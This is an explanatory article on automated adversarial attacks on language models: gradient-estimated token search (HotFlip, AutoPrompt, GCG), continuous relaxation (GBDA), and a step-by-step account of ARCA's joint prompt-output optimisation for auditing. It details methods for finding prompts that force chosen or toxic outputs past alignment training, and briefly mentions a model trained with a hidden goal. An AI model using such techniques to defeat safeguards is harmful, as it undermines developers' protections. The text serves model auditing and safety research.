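# Joint optimisation of prompts and outputs in adversarial attacks on language models

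## Tokens, probabilities and gradient estimates

An adversarial attack on a language model is a search for text that makes the model behave in a way its developers did not want. In many automated attacks, called fixed-target attacks, the attacker chooses an output, or just its opening phrase, and a program searches for a prompt that produces it. In joint optimisation, the program can change both the prompt and the output. It searches for a pair in which the model gives that output to that prompt and the pair shows some behaviour of interest, such as a French prompt with an English reply. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, proposed this as a way to examine models before release and introduced the main algorithm for it, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced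 the best-known fixed-target attack, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

ARCA and GCG both improve a piece of text one token at a time. Both find promising changes with a gradient-based estimate that comes from a 2017 attack on text classifiers. The differences between them are hard to follow without knowing how that estimate works and how it goes wrong.

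### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks. The usual procedure, byte-pair encoding, builds the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, from a sample of text. It repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighbouring bytes or characters and gives that pair its own number (tutorial *bpe from scratch*). The vocabulary of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model and one of the two that Jones and colleagues audited, has 50,257 entries (*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 2025).

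Token numbers are arbitrary labels. Token 1,000 has no more in common with token 1,001 than with token 40,000. The model therefore first looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row for token $v$ is its embedding, $e_v$, a vector of real numbers learned in training. The network uses this vector and the token's position for all later computation about an input token.

### The probability of an output

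An autoregressive language model takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every vocabulary entry as the next token. The probability of a longer output follows from the chain rule: multiply the probability of each output token, given the prompt and all the output tokens before it. With logarithms the product becomes a sum. For a prompt $x$ and an output $o = (o_1, \ldots, o_n)$,

$$\log p(o \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(o_i \mid x, o_1, \ldots, o_{i-1}).$$

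Suppose a model given the prompt "The weather today is" assigns a probability of 0.6 to "very" as the next token and, once "very" has been added, 0.4 to "warm". The output "very warm" then has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Adding the natural logarithms of the two probabilities gives −0.51 − 0.92 = −1.43, which is the logarithm of 0.24.

A decoding rule turns the model's probabilities into a reply. Greedy decoding appends the most probable next token to the sequence and repeats, producing the greedy completion of the prompt, $f(x)$. Each prompt has exactly one greedy completion of a given length, so anyone with the model can check a claimed prompt-output pair by running it once. Chat services often draw tokens at random from the distribution instead, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

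The greedy completion may not be the most probable output overall. Suppose in the weather example that "cold" is the first token with the remaining probability of 0.4, and that "and" follows "cold" with probability 0.9. "Cold and" then has probability 0.36, compared with 0.24 for "very warm". If "warm" is the most likely token after "very", greedy decoding still returns "very warm", because it chooses "very" first and cannot revise that choice.

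### Why text is hard to search

An attacker can fool an image classifier by computing how its error changes with each pixel, moving every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeating. This method, called gradient ascent, works because a slightly changed pixel value is still valid. Tokens can't be changed gradually in this way. A vector partway between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" doesn't correspond to any token in the vocabulary, so it can't be entered as text. An attacker could optimise the embeddings freely and then round each one to the nearest token, but this can undo the attack's progress because the score was computed for the unrounded embeddings.

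Exhaustive search is infeasible even for very short prompts and outputs. With GPT-2's vocabulary, three prompt tokens and two output tokens make 50,257⁵ pairs, or about 3 × 10²³. Testing them all at a million pairs a second would take about ten billion years. Each three-token prompt has only one two-token greedy completion, so the model would produce the paired output under greedy decoding for only about one pair in 2.5 billion.

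A more modest plan is to find the best token for one position while keeping all the others fixed, then move to the next position. Even this takes a lot of computation, because scoring every candidate exactly at a single position requires one forward pass (one run of the network) per vocabulary entry, or about 50,000 runs to change one token.

### The first-order estimate

Predicting the scores from a gradient avoids that computation. If every token in the prompt except one is fixed, the score of the whole text is a function $g(v)$ of the token $v$ in the free position. The score might be the log-probability of some output. The network receives $v$ only as the vector $e_v$, so it can compute a score for any vector, including those that belong to no token. The 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary are therefore points in a space where the score varies smoothly.

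Let $u$ be the token now in the position. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradient $\nabla g(u)$, the direction from $e_u$ in which the score rises fastest. Taylor's theorem describes the score at a small displacement $\delta$ from $e_u$ as

$$g(e_u + \delta) = g(e_u) + \delta \cdot \nabla g(u) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta + \ldots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which record how the score curves. Set $\delta = e_v - e_u$, the displacement that carries the old token to the new one, and drop everything after the linear term:

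$$g(v) \approx g(u) + (e_v - e_u) \cdot \nabla g(u).$$

Of the terms on the right, only $e_v \cdot \nabla g(u)$ depends on the candidate. To rank the whole vocabulary, a program multiplies the embedding table by one gradient vector. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found this cheaper than a single forward pass for every model they considered. (Output tokens bring a complication, because a token's own probability does not pass through its embedding; ARCA handles that part separately.)

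The same formula has uses outside attacks. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it to a reward model, a network that scores whole answers, to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. This takes a single backward pass, whereas replacing the tokens one by one would take one forward pass per token.

The formula ignores curvature, and the leading part of the resulting error grows with the square of the distance between $e_u$ and $e_v$. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, the score were $g(t) = t - t^2$, and the current token were at 0, where the slope is 1. For a replacement at 0.1, the estimated gain is 0.1 and the true gain is 0.09. For a replacement at 2, the estimated gain is 2, but the score actually falls by 2. The estimate would therefore rank the worse candidate first. Real token embeddings are not close together, so a swap usually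 covers a large distance, and a large predicted gain may reflect little more than that distance.

### From one best guess to a shortlist

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) relies on the estimate alone. Its target was a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. HotFlip computes the gradient with respect to each character's one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the character's own index and 0 everywhere else, and makes the swap with the largest estimated increase in the classifier's error. For several swaps it runs a beam search, which keeps the few partly altered texts with the highest total estimated gains at each stage. With ten texts in the beam and up to a tenth of the characters changed, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the test articles, even when only errors made with 90% confidence counted.

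Taking the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector or the embedding gives the same ranking of candidate tokens, although the literature sometimes treats these as rival methods. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on prompts that activate chosen features inside a model, explains that a one-hot gradient exists because looking up a row in the embedding table is the same as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector. By the chain rule, the one-hot gradient's entry for token $v$ is therefore $e_v \cdot \nabla g(u)$. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for vocabulary entries that models mishandle, credits embedding gradients with better accuracy than HotFlip's one-hot gradients. It also objects, more soundly, that HotFlip tests only one candidate per step, so a single bad estimate determines the substitution.

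In 2019, Wallace and colleagues searched for universal triggers, short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen prediction when placed in front of any input. Their program starts from a dummy trigger such as "the the the", averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, and uses it to estimate the best $k$ candidate tokens for each position. It then runs the model on those candidates and keeps the ones with the best true loss. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, a one-word trigger cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the cases where it did follow. They had to loosen the goal for GPT-2, because a good language model continues whatever the user has written, so no trigger will produce one particular sentence after every input. Instead, they raised the probability of a set of about thirty hand-written racist statements.

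*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same two stages to study models rather than attack them. It tested what masked language models, which fill in blanks, had learnt before anyone adapted them to a task. The method picks one position, shortlists the $k$ tokens with the best estimates (10 or 100 in the sentiment tests), and uses $k$ forward passes to score them exactly. With no further training, RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews correctly 91.4% of the time with AutoPrompt's prompts, against 85.2% with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

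HotFlip needs the gradient estimate to rank the best token first, whereas AutoPrompt shortlists the top $k$ tokens and only needs a good one to be among them. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the true gradient in GCG with the output of a small learned predictor. The method tolerates prediction errors because it still uses the exact loss to make the final choice. However, exact scoring cannot recover a token that was left off the shortlist, and a token far from the current one is easily left off because its estimate can be badly wrong. GlitchMiner addresses this by considering only tokens near the current one, where the estimate is reliable, but this makes its moves smaller.

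### Continuous relaxation

The other approach makes the problem smooth so that ordinary gradient descent applies, and returns to real tokens only at the end. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack). GBDA adjusts a table of numbers $\Theta$ instead of a text. The table has one row per position and one column per vocabulary entry, and each row defines a probability distribution over tokens. The network can process a distribution if it receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a position that is 70% "cat" and 30% "dog" enters as $0.7\,e_{cat} + 0.3\,e_{dog}$.

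The aim is a table from which random draws make good attacks, and a random draw of a discrete token blocks the gradient. GBDA gets past this with the Gumbel-softmax, from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). One way to draw a token from a distribution is to add a random number $g = -\log(-\log r)$ to each token's log-probability, with $r$ uniform between 0 and 1, and take the token with the largest total. The Gumbel-softmax keeps the noise but replaces "take the largest" with a smooth weighting. The weight of token $j$ at position $i$ is

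$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how close the result is to a real token. If two tokens have noisy totals of 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.1$ the first token's weight is more than 0.9999, so the result is practically a real token. At $T = 10$ the two weights are almost equal.

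GBDA brought the accuracy of three transformer classifiers below 10% on almost every dataset Guo and colleagues tried. But the search optimises mixtures of tokens, from which the attacker must then draw actual text, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some texts drawn from a successful probability table fail. Their program therefore keeps drawing until the classifier errs or the attempts run out. Failed draws are tolerable when any wrong label will do, but they matter far more when the attack must produce one exact string. When Zou and colleagues tried GBDA on that task in 2023, it achieved no exact matches.

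### Chat models, access and success

The models in these early studies were classifiers, blank-fillers and plain text predictors. A modern chatbot has also gone through alignment training after learning to predict text. Zou and colleagues use "alignment" in a narrow sense, to mean efforts to stop a model from generating harmful content. An aligned model here is a chat model whose developers trained it to refuse harmful requests.

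Before a chatbot receives the user's words, software inserts them into a chat template, which adds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and markers for where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. An attacker controls only the user's part. A search has to keep the surrounding tokens in place, because every probability in the chain rule depends on them.

All the searches above need white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients as well as its replies. Developers have this for their own models, and anyone has it for a model with published weights. Attackers without it can sometimes use a trigger built on another model. Wallace and colleagues found that a trigger built on the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, also worked on the 345-million-parameter version.

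Studies summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack met the study's own criterion. These criteria vary considerably. Wallace and colleagues required an exact match with the target answer when they attacked question-answering models. Zou and colleagues report 88 successes out of 100 on the chat model Vicuna when the output had to match a target string, and 99 out of 100 when it had to show a harmful behaviour. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) adopts a looser test from Zou and colleagues, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of about thirty listed phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This test counts gibberish as a success and a fully compliant answer that includes the word "illegal" as a failure.

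## Searching for a prompt and an output as one problem

An auditor who fixes an output in advance can only look for failures that somebody has already thought of. Jones and colleagues start instead from a score. The auditor writes a function that rates how well a prompt and an output together show some behaviour, and a program looks for a high-scoring pair that the model really produces. The function is the auditing objective, $\phi(x, o)$, and the problem is

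$$\underset{(x,\,o)}{\text{maximise}}\ \phi(x, o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = o.$$

Here $x$ ranges over all prompts of a chosen length and $o$ over all outputs of a chosen length. For language switching, $\phi(x, o) = \text{French}(x) + \text{English}(o)$, where each term measures how strongly the text belongs to that language. Without the constraint that the model outputs $o$ when given $x$, the problem would be trivial, because any clearly French prompt could be paired with any clearly English output.

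Because the two terms are added, a high value in one can make up for a low value in the other. For example, an English prompt with an English output gets the full score on the output term even though the prompt isn't French. Jones and colleagues therefore count a success only if the prompt's tokens average more than 0.5 on the French score and the output's tokens average more than 0.5 on the English score.

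### What the auditor knows about the output

In reversal, the auditor knows the exact output $o^*$ and wants a prompt whose greedy completion is that string. The objective is 1 if $o = o^*$ and 0 otherwise, so a program can fix the output to $o^*$ from the start and optimise only the prompt. In one test, Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, complete with the names of the 100 serving US senators.

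An auditor may also fix only the opening phrase $t$ of the reply, as GCG does with an affirmative opening. The probabilities of all replies that start with $t$ sum to $p(t \mid x)$, so the task is still reversal, but with a shorter target string. The search does not control what the model writes after $t$.

Joint optimisation is useful when the auditor knows only a property of the output, such as being in English. The probability of producing an output with that property is a sum over an astronomical number of strings. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, draw a similar distinction between "string elicitation", which requires an exact match, and "rubric elicitation", which requires a reply that meets a description. One of their rubrics describes a reply that attributes the blue appearance of veins to deoxygenated blood, a common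 misconception that many different sentences could express. When the target is an exact string or opening phrase, letting the output tokens change would only allow the search to move away from it.

Leaving the output open also helps because some outputs have no prompt that produces them. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257 times as many four-token outputs as three-token prompts. Each prompt has only one greedy four-token completion, so three-token prompts can produce at most one in 50,257 of these outputs. A fixed-target attack limited to three-token prompts will fail on any of the others, however good the optimiser is, but a joint search can move to an output that a prompt does produce.

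A model's probabilities are a poor guide to which outputs a prompt can make it produce. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tried to control a model's next token by adding up to ten tokens before a passage from Wikipedia. Across three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, they could obtain the passage's true next token at least 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens that the model had originally rated most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. Adding four tokens or fewer was enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

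### From a constraint to a penalty

Gradient-based methods cannot use the constraint $f(x) = o$. A small change to the prompt's embeddings usually leaves the greedy completion unchanged, but occasionally switches it abruptly to a different one, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The probability $p(o \mid x)$, by contrast, changes smoothly, and a high enough value guarantees that the constraint holds.

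The threshold is one half. Suppose $p(o \mid x) > 0.5$, and write $q_i$ for the probability of the output token $o_i$ given the prompt and the output tokens before it. By the chain rule,

$$p(o \mid x) = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n.$$

No factor exceeds 1, so the product cannot be larger than any of its factors. Every $q_i$ is therefore above 0.5. The other tokens at position $i$ share the remaining probability, which is less than 0.5, so $o_i$ is the most likely token. Greedy decoding therefore chooses $o_1$, then $o_2$ given $o_1$, and so on to the end of the output, which gives $f(x) = o$.

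Jones and colleagues state the guarantee for a probability of "at least 0.5", but it strictly holds only above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, two tokens can tie, and the result then depends on how the program breaks ties.

The converse fails because greedy decoding compares tokens one position at a time, without computing the probability of the whole output. If each of twenty tokens has probability 0.9, greedy decoding returns all twenty, but the whole output has probability 0.12. It can also choose a token with probability 0.4 if the two alternatives have probability 0.3 each. If an output's probability is below one half, greedy decoding can even return a less probable output instead, as in the weather example.

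The guarantee suggests a way to get rid of the awkward constraint. Replace $f(x) = o$ with the stricter requirement $\log p(o \mid x) + \log 2 > 0$, which says that the probability exceeds one half. Then move this requirement into the objective with a positive multiplier $\lambda$, the standard treatment of a constraint in optimisation:

$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda\big(\log p(o \mid x) + \log 2\big).$$

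The term $\lambda \log 2$ is the same for every pair, so dropping it changes no ranking. What remains is the relaxed objective,

$$\underset{(x,\,o)}{\text{maximise}}\ \phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x).$$

Jones and colleagues reach this formula more directly by adding the log-probability to $\phi$ and treating $\lambda$ as a setting to choose. Either way, the requirement becomes a preference, so the search can accept an output that the model is unlikely to produce if $\phi$ is high enough to compensate.

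The value of $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between $\phi$ and the log-probability. One extra point of $\phi$ offsets a drop of $1/\lambda$ in the log-probability, which means dividing the probability by $e^{1/\lambda}$. This factor is about 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 7.4 at $\lambda = 0.5$. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore favours outputs that show the behaviour over outputs that the model would give anyway.

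ARCA still has to test the original constraint, so it runs the model on the current prompt and stops only if the greedy completion matches the current output and $\phi$ exceeds a chosen threshold. Jones and colleagues found that the completion often matches even when the output's probability is much lower than 0.5, so requiring a probability above 0.5 to guarantee a match would discard good pairs.

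### A search with two prompts and three outputs

A small example with two prompts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three one-token outputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, shows what can go wrong. For either prompt, $\phi$ is 0 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 2 for $c$. The table gives the model's probabilities and the relaxed score of each prompt-output pair at three values of $\lambda$.

| Pair | $\phi$ | Probability | Log-probability | Score, $\lambda = 1$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.9$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
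|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1, a)$ | 0 | 0.70 | −0.357 | −0.357 | −0.321 | −0.178 |
| $(x_1, b)$ | 1 | 0.25 | −1.386 | −0.386 | −0.248 | 0.307 |
| $(x_1, c)$ | 2 | 0.05 | −2.996 | −0.996 | −0.696 | 0.502 |
| $(x_2, a)$ | 0 | 0.30 | −1.204 | −1.204 | −1.084 | −0.602 |
| $(x_2, b)$ | 1 | 0.60 | −0.511 | 0.489 | 0.540 | 0.745 |
| $(x_2, c)$ | 2 | 0.10 | −2.303 | −0.303 | −0.072 | 0.849 |

The greedy completion of $x_1$ is $a$, and that of $x_2$ is $b$. Only $(x_1, a)$ and $(x_2, b)$ satisfy the constraint, and $(x_2, b)$ has the higher $\phi$, so it is the right answer. Output $c$ would give a higher $\phi$, but neither prompt produces it.

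The search starts at $(x_1, a)$. It picks the better prompt for the current output, then the best output for the current prompt, and repeats until nothing changes. This method of improving a score by changing one variable while the others stay fixed is called coordinate ascent. ARCA applies it token by token.

At $\lambda = 1$ the search never leaves its starting pair, $x_1$ and $a$. With output $a$, prompt $x_1$ scores −0.357 and $x_2$ scores −1.204, so the prompt stays the same. With prompt $x_1$, the three outputs score −0.357, −0.386 and −0.996, so the output stays the same too. Switching from $a$ to $b$ would gain one point of $\phi$, which is enough to offset dividing the probability by about 2.7, but the switch would divide it by 2.8.

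At $\lambda = 0.5$ the search returns a pair that fails the constraint. With output $a$, the prompt stays at $x_1$, which scores −0.178 against −0.602 for $x_2$. The best output for $x_1$ is then $c$, with 0.502 against 0.307 for $b$ and −0.178 for $a$. With $c$, $x_2$ scores higher than $x_1$, at 0.849 against 0.502. The best output for $x_2$ is still $c$, with 0.849 against 0.745 for $b$ and −0.602 for $a$, so the search ends at $(x_2, c)$. This pair fails because the model's greedy completion of $x_2$ is $b$, and $c$ has only a 10% probability.

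At $\lambda = 0.9$ the search succeeds. With output $a$, prompt $x_1$ scores −0.321 and $x_2$ scores −1.084, so the search again keeps $x_1$. The outputs for $x_1$ score −0.321, −0.248 and −0.696, so the search changes $a$ to $b$. With output $b$, $x_2$ scores 0.540 and $x_1$ scores −0.248, so the search changes the prompt to $x_2$. The outputs for $x_2$ score −1.084, 0.540 and −0.072, so the search stays at $(x_2, b)$.

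The search fails at $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ for different reasons. At $\lambda = 1$, the correct pair has the highest score in the table, but from $(x_1, a)$ the search would have to change the prompt and the output at once to reach it. New starting points help, since four of the six possible starts lead to $(x_2, b)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the solution to the relaxed problem is itself wrong. All six starts end at $(x_2, c)$, and a perfect optimiser would also return it. From $(x_1, a)$, the search finds the right pair for any $\lambda$ between about 0.56 and 0.97, but nobody could know this range in advance on a real model.

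### What the search gains from a free output

A prompt determines its greedy completion, so every pair that satisfies the constraint has the form $(x, f(x))$. It follows that

$$\max_{(x,\,o)\,:\,f(x)=o} \phi(x, o) = \max_x\, \phi(x, f(x)).$$

A search over prompts alone has exactly the same solutions as the joint problem, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge this alternative. They argue for joint search because it can change the output directly towards the desired behaviour, whereas a prompt-only search can change the output only through the prompt. They expect this to matter most for rare behaviours, where the optimiser has little information to guide it.

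The argument concerns how a search reaches a solution, and it is plausible. Suppose almost every French prompt gets a French reply. Changing one token of the prompt usually produces another French reply with much the same value of $\phi(x, f(x))$, so these values don't show which change came closest to producing English. A joint search can put English tokens in the output positions first. After that, each change to the prompt affects $\log p(o \mid x)$, even while the model's actual reply is still in French. The successful search at $\lambda = 0.9$ did this when it passed through $(x_1, b)$, which is not a solution. Having $b$ as the output made $x_2$ score better than $x_1$.

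In that example, however, a prompt-only search does better. It runs the model on both prompts, finds $\phi = 0$ for $x_1$ and $\phi = 1$ for $x_2$, and stops with the right answer. It has no $\lambda$ to choose and cannot return a prompt paired with an output that the model doesn't produce from it. Joint search has an advantage only when there are too many prompts to try and the scores of their completions don't help choose which to try next.

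A prompt-only search can also get a smoother signal by scoring more than the greedy completion. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), the model samples a continuation of the prompt, a utility function scores the result, and only the prompt is optimised. In the example, the average $\phi$ over the model's possible outputs is 0.35 for $x_1$ and 0.80 for $x_2$, so comparing averages identifies the right prompt without an output variable. On a real model, the average has to be estimated from samples. If the behaviour appears once in a million replies, a thousand samples will almost certainly all score zero and give the search no signal. A joint search can still compute the probability of one particular output, however small.

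In the 2023 paper's experiments where the output was not fixed, Jones and colleagues compared ARCA only with AutoPrompt, and both methods optimised the joint objective. The comparison shows which of the two handles that objective better, but not how well a good prompt-only search would have done.

### High scores without the behaviour

An optimiser will use any pair of prompt and output that raises the score, including pairs that no human auditor would accept. The simplest example is a prompt that contains the target string and an instruction to repeat it. Such a prompt often makes the model produce the target, but it shows only that the model can repeat text. Li and colleagues trained a language model to write prompts for given outputs, and in some training runs it learnt mainly to write "repeat after me" followed by the output.

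When Jones and colleagues reverse a model, they ban shared tokens between the prompt and the output. Their rule is broader than a ban on identical tokens, which would let "Teacher" produce "teacher". It ignores capitals and spaces, and it excludes any prompt token that starts with all but the last letter of an output token or that forms the beginning of one. If "teacher" is an output token, the prompt can't contain "teachers" or "teach". For very short tokens, the rule excludes only exact repeats.

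"Teaching" and "instructor" both pass this test, though. The rule applies to tokens, and the tokeniser can split the same word in different ways. In published results, GPT-2 completes the prompt "kward and" with "awkward", and "HUSH NY tv" with "hush". A ban on copying can also hide a real failure, such as a model repeating a password it was told to keep secret.

For behaviours that involve a contrast between prompt and output, the objective itself can rule out some overlap between the two. In the search for harmless prompts with toxic outputs, a pair counts only if every prompt token has a toxicity probability below 0.01 and at least one output token has a probability above 0.5. The token that makes the output toxic therefore can't also be in the prompt.

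Toxicity brings a different problem, because the program needs a classifier to recognise it. Jones and colleagues found that when they put a neural toxicity classifier directly into the objective, the optimiser returned text that the classifier labelled toxic but that was not. Because a neural classifier scores tokens in combination, a search through enough combinations will find some that it misclassifies. Other adversarial attacks exploit the same weakness.

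Their remedy was to score each token separately. They ran a classifier on single tokens to get a toxicity probability $p_{\text{tox}}$ for each, and then used

$$\phi(x, o) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\big(1 - p_{\text{tox}}(x_i)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{tox}}(o_i).$$

A token's score no longer depends on its neighbours, so odd combinations of tokens get no extra score. The program can also compute all the scores once and look them up in a table during the search.

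The drawback is that the objective scores each token separately, so insults made entirely of innocent words score low and some innocent phrases score high. The search returned "metal body" and "black hole", for example, presumably because each contains a token that looks suspicious on its own. A person can quickly discard these outputs, but a success rate that relies on the per-token test would count them.

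The search for language switching has the same problem. Jones and colleagues score each token with a language identifier that covers 176 languages. Many of the "French" prompts they found are strings of French-looking pieces, some of which, such as "latitude" and "affluent", are also English words. One prompt, "latitudeest est", has the completion "uary in the", probably because GPT-2 completed the final "est" as "estuary". This counts as a French prompt with an English reply under the per-token scores, but it isn't a real example of a model switching languages.

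Prompts can also be gibberish, because nothing in the relaxed objective favours readable text. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the problem being ill-posed, because asking only for a prompt that makes an answer likely does not determine which prompt to return. The method adds a prior, a probability distribution that describes which prompts are plausible before considering the answer, and samples prompts from the resulting posterior.

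The 2023 paper uses a simpler version of this idea. It adds a perplexity term, the average log-probability that the model assigns to each prompt token after the first:

$$\phi_{\text{perp}}(x) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i=2}^{m} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

If the objective instead contained the full sum of log-probabilities, with weight 1 on both the prompt and the output, by the chain rule it would favour text that is likely under the model from beginning to end. Averaging weakens this preference, because in an eight-token prompt a weight of 1 on the perplexity term gives each token's log-probability a weight of only one seventh. Jones and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 for reversal and from 0 to 0.6 when the output was open. A higher weight favours more natural prompts but makes the optimiser more likely to choose them over prompts that show the behaviour.

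They also fixed the start of some prompts to an ordinary phrase, such as "She said" or "Did you hear that", and searched only over the tokens after it. This gives the prompt a recognisable context, but the rest can still be nonsense. The full prompt for "black hole" was "Did you hear that quantum predicted miniature".

Whether gibberish prompts matter depends on the purpose of the audit. An attacker can type any string that works, so a meaningless prompt exposes a real vulnerability, although Li and colleagues point out that such prompts are easy to detect. An auditor who wants to know what ordinary users will encounter learns much less from them.

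### Auditing, filtering and failed searches

A developer who can write down $\phi$ could also use it as a filter, with the deployed system computing $\phi$ for each reply and withholding those that score too high. Jones and colleagues argue for searching before release, partly because mistakes do less harm at that stage. If an audit wrongly flags "metal body", a reviewer can discard the result, whereas a filter that makes the same mistake deprives a user of a good answer, and these losses can fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. Withholding an answer may also be dangerous in itself, because a model that steers a robot or a car may have to give the next instruction while the machine is moving.

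They add that filtering slows down every reply, whereas an audit takes time only once, before release. This is true of an objective that requires running a large neural network, but much less so of the per-token scores in their experiments, which a filter could look up in a table with almost no delay.

Jones and colleagues argue that auditing has an advantage over filtering when $\phi$ detects only some failures. A filter lets through every bad reply that scores low, while an audit needs only a few high-scoring examples, because they can reveal a class of failures for the developer to repair. The repair also has to work for examples the search did not find. Jones and colleagues didn't test this, since they found failures in GPT-2 and GPT-J but did not train them away. A developer can audit a model before release and filter its replies afterwards, and the untested repair is a good reason to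 do both.

A filter also has the advantage over an audit of acting on the replies that users receive. An audit that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, and Jones and colleagues list certifying that a failure is absent among the problems they have not solved. In the small example, the search at $\lambda = 1$ stopped without success although a valid pair was one prompt and one output away. On a real model, a valid pair might also be longer than the lengths the auditor chose, or show the behaviour in a way that $\phi$ does not detect. Bhargava and colleagues make the same point about reachability. Each successful search proves that an output is reachable, so successes give a lower bound on what a model can produce, but failures do not give an upper bound.

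Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, asked how often a random input would make a chosen token the top prediction of transformers with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities were known and lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Methods that searched through input tokens often found no input that triggered the token, and so estimated its probability as zero. These were sampling methods rather than ARCA, but the event was the same as $f(x) = o$ for a one-token output, and the models were far smaller than GPT-2.

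A failed search gives an auditor some information if the auditor knows how often the method succeeds when there is something to find. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports this rate for a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. An auditing agent, itself a language model equipped with tools, identified the goal in 13% of its runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. If an auditor thinks a similar goal is as likely to be present as not, and the agents never raise false alarms, one failed run lowers the probability from 50% to about 47%, and a failed pooled audit lowers it to about 37%. This calculation is possible only because the researchers planted the goal themselves, and nobody knows the detection rate for an unknown failure in a new model.

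Statistical testing can answer the narrower question of how often a behaviour will appear in ordinary use. The difficulty is scale, because an evaluation might cover only thousands of examples, as Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* explains. *Forecasting Rare LLM Behaviors* (2025) therefore extrapolates from estimates of how likely each query is to elicit the behaviour. It finds that the logarithm of the highest of these probabilities follows a power law in the number of queries, so a set of 1,000 queries can give a forecast for a deployment with 100,000. The forecast holds for queries that resemble those in the test set, so it does not cover prompts that an attacker has optimised token by token.

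## How ARCA updates one token at a time

ARCA applies coordinate ascent to the relaxed objective, $\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$, and treats every token of the prompt and the output as a separate coordinate. Like AutoPrompt, it ranks the vocabulary with an estimate that takes little compute, then calculates exact scores only for a shortlist.

ARCA's estimate differs from AutoPrompt's in two ways. For output tokens, ARCA computes one part of the score exactly because the usual gradient misses it. ARCA also averages gradients taken at random tokens, whereas AutoPrompt uses only the gradient at the current token.

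### The steps

The auditor chooses the objective $\phi$, the weight $\lambda$, the prompt length $m$, the output length $n$, a threshold $\tau$ for $\phi$, and a maximum number of cycles. Below, $o_{<i}$ stands for the output tokens before position $i$ and $o_{>i}$ for those after it. Jones and colleagues describe the following search.

1. Fill all $m + n$ positions with random tokens from the vocabulary.
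2. Go to the first prompt position. Make $k$ copies of the text and put a random token in that position of each copy. In every copy, compute the gradient of the relaxed objective with respect to the embedding in that position. Average the $k$ gradients to get one vector, $\bar{g}$.
3. Give every vocabulary entry $v$ the estimated score $e_v \cdot \bar{g}$, and shortlist the $k$ entries with the highest estimates.
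4. Compute the relaxed objective exactly for each token on the shortlist, and put the best one in the position.
5. Check whether $f(x) = o$ and $\phi(x, o) > \tau$. If both hold, return the pair and stop.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the remaining prompt positions, from left to right.
7. Do the same for the output positions, but change the estimate in step 3 to $\lambda \log p(v \mid x, o_{<i}) + e_v \cdot \bar{g}$. The log-probability is exact, and $\bar{g}$ is now the average gradient of the rest of the objective.
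8. Start a new cycle at step 2. If the search reaches the maximum number of cycles without success, report failure.

In reversal, the output never changes, so the program skips step 7. It also skips any prompt positions that the auditor has filled with a fixed phrase.

Because of step 5, ARCA returns the first pair that passes the test, which may not be the pair with the highest $\phi$. Each run returns at most one pair, so an auditor who wants many examples has to run the search again from new random tokens.

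In step 4, the published pseudocode requires the new token to come from the shortlist, which may not include the current token. If every shortlisted token is worse than the current one, the program still makes the swap and the score falls, which never happens in strict coordinate ascent. ARCA can therefore lose a good token, but it can also sometimes leave a poor solution where ordinary coordinate ascent would stay.

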